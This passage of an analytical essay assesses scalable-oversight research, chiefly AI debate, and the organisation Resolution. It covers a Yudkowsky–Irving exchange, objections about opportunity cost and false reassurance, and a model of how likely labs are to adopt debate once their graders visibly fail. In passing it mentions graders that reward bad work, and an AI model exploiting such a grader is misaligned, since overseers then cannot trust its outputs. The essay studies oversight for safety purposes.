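In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. They spoke at the ILIAD III conference, and discussed Resolution's theory of impact. According to *Transcript* by gustaf (2026), they began by each stating beliefs that they expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions, or anything close to them, and Irving signalled with his hand that he strongly disagreed.

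The answer to that question affects each theory of impact differently. If Yudkowsky is right, having debate ready for a pause won't save anyone, because labs would either use it badly or find that it wasn't enough. Better components would mostly make models more capable. Research on obstacles could still help, but only by persuading people not to build superintelligence. If Irving is right that the problem may be within reach, the same research could also help labs find a method that works. Resolution has some value in both cases because it is willing to publish obstacles, although a proof that one protocol fails is much weaker than a proof that all of them do.

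### Opportunity cost and false reassurance

Even if oversight research has some value, the people doing it might be more useful working on something else. The shortage of experienced researchers is probably a bigger constraint than money. Resolution's grant took only six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. But Resolution says the lack of experienced people is holding back other new organisations, and admits that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse.

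Irving makes a related argument that many safety researchers at labs should move to governments or non-profits, because labs already employ so many that one more adds relatively little. Resolution itself recruited from AISI, a government institute, and AISI's loss of those staff partly offsets what Resolution gained.

A second objection is that the research could make people feel safer than they are. DeepMind's published safety plan includes debate, but nothing shows that the company has trained Gemini with it. An official who read the plan might reasonably think the problem was under control. The researchers themselves might regard debate as a weak measure and work on it only because they see little hope of anything stronger.

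In 2024, a critic and a defender of this research argued about both objections online, prompted by Google DeepMind's study of debate with weak judges, by Kenton and colleagues. The critic thought that debate research would fix only the failures people understand, so the apparent risk would fall much further than the real risk. Reckless developers wouldn't be paying attention anyway, so the critic thought the people most likely to be misled were careful engineers and officials, who might otherwise have demanded stronger measures.

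The defender replied that an argument this general would also count against most safety work in other fields. Engineers introduced seat belts without much thought about whether people would drive less carefully, and the roads still became safer. The critic answered that car makers understand cars far better than AI developers understand their models, and can learn from accidents, whereas a single AI failure might be impossible to recover from. The defender doubted that safety work affects labs' behaviour much, arguing that if all work on building safer AI stopped tomorrow, labs would probably carry on at almost the same speed.

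What remained was a question of opportunity cost, and the defender said the answer depended on three things:

- how willing people are to pay large costs for safety,
- how much time is left to develop a stronger measure and put it into practice,
- how feasible the stronger measure is.

The defender was more optimistic about willingness and time than lab safety researchers generally seemed to be, but pessimistic about feasibility. For example, the defender gave a complete ban on frontier AI research less than a 5% chance. The critic found that estimate reasonable but said that how much safety the weak and strong measures would each provide also mattered. A measure with a small chance of adoption may still be the better choice if the easier ones won't prevent a catastrophe.

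The delays that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted in 2026 partly support the defender's optimism about labs' willingness to make sacrifices. But they are tiny compared with a ban, and they don't show that governments could enforce anything stronger.

The critic would have supported most practical research on debate if there were 25 years left. With less time, the critic thought the priority should be to find out how debate could fail catastrophically and how anyone would know in advance, and that higher benchmark scores would add little. That priority is close to Resolution's plan to look for obstacles. The objection about false reassurance is therefore stronger against researchers who report that debate works a little better than against those who show why it might not work at all.

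### Adoption today and adoption after a failure

For theories that depend on a lab adopting a full protocol, two probabilities matter, and sceptics usually discuss only one of them. Let a be the chance that a lab adopts debate while its simple graders still seem to work. Let b be the chance that it adopts debate after those graders have visibly failed and something, such as a pause, has given it time to replace them. If s is the chance of such a failure with enough time to respond, the overall chance of adoption is

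a × (1 − s) + b × s.

The table shows the results under different assumptions. Without earlier research, no lab could adopt debate today, and few could develop it in time after a failure.

| Assumptions (illustrative) | a | s | b | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier research | 0% | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| A tested method is ready | 2% | 20% | 40% | 9.6% |
| Ready, but no lab adopts it today | 0% | 20% | 40% | 8.0% |
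| Ready, and adoption today is twice as likely | 4% | 20% | 40% | 11.2% |
| Ready, and adoption after a failure is twice as likely | 2% | 20% | 80% | 17.6% |

On these numbers, the research raises the chance of adoption by 8.6 percentage points, or by 7 points if the sceptics are completely right about today. Doubling the chance of adoption after a failure adds 8 points, compared with 1.6 for doubling the chance of adoption today. To show that the research is nearly worthless, a sceptic therefore has to argue that labs would refuse debate even when they needed a new grader and had time to build one.

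A protocol may fail even if a lab adopts it. If debate has a one-in-four chance of working on frontier models, the 9.6% in the table becomes 2.4%. The calculation also leaves out the value of finding obstacles and helping labs choose between cheaper methods, which research can do even if labs never adopt debate.

The same formula gives an estimate of the harm false reassurance might do. If the research made people complacent and cut the chance of a timely response from 20% to 10%, the chance of adoption would fall from 9.6% to 5.8%. That is still higher than it would be without the research. But complacency would also make other useful responses from a lab or government less likely, such as improving security or stopping a dangerous training run.

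Work on oversight and work on a slowdown can make each other more valuable. Raising s by five percentage points increases the chance of adoption by 1.9 points if a tested method is ready, but by only 0.25 points if not. This is a reply to the opportunity-cost objection, but it applies mainly to short delays. If governments secured a ten-year delay, researchers could develop debate in that time, and starting early would matter much less.

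There is hardly any evidence about b. OpenAI spent its 2026 pauses on security and monitoring, so they are weak evidence of whether a lab would replace its graders. A lab could learn more by running a drill. It could choose a task on which its usual grader is known to reward bad work, give a small team three months to train with debate instead, and see whether the result is good enough for the people in charge of the main training run to use.
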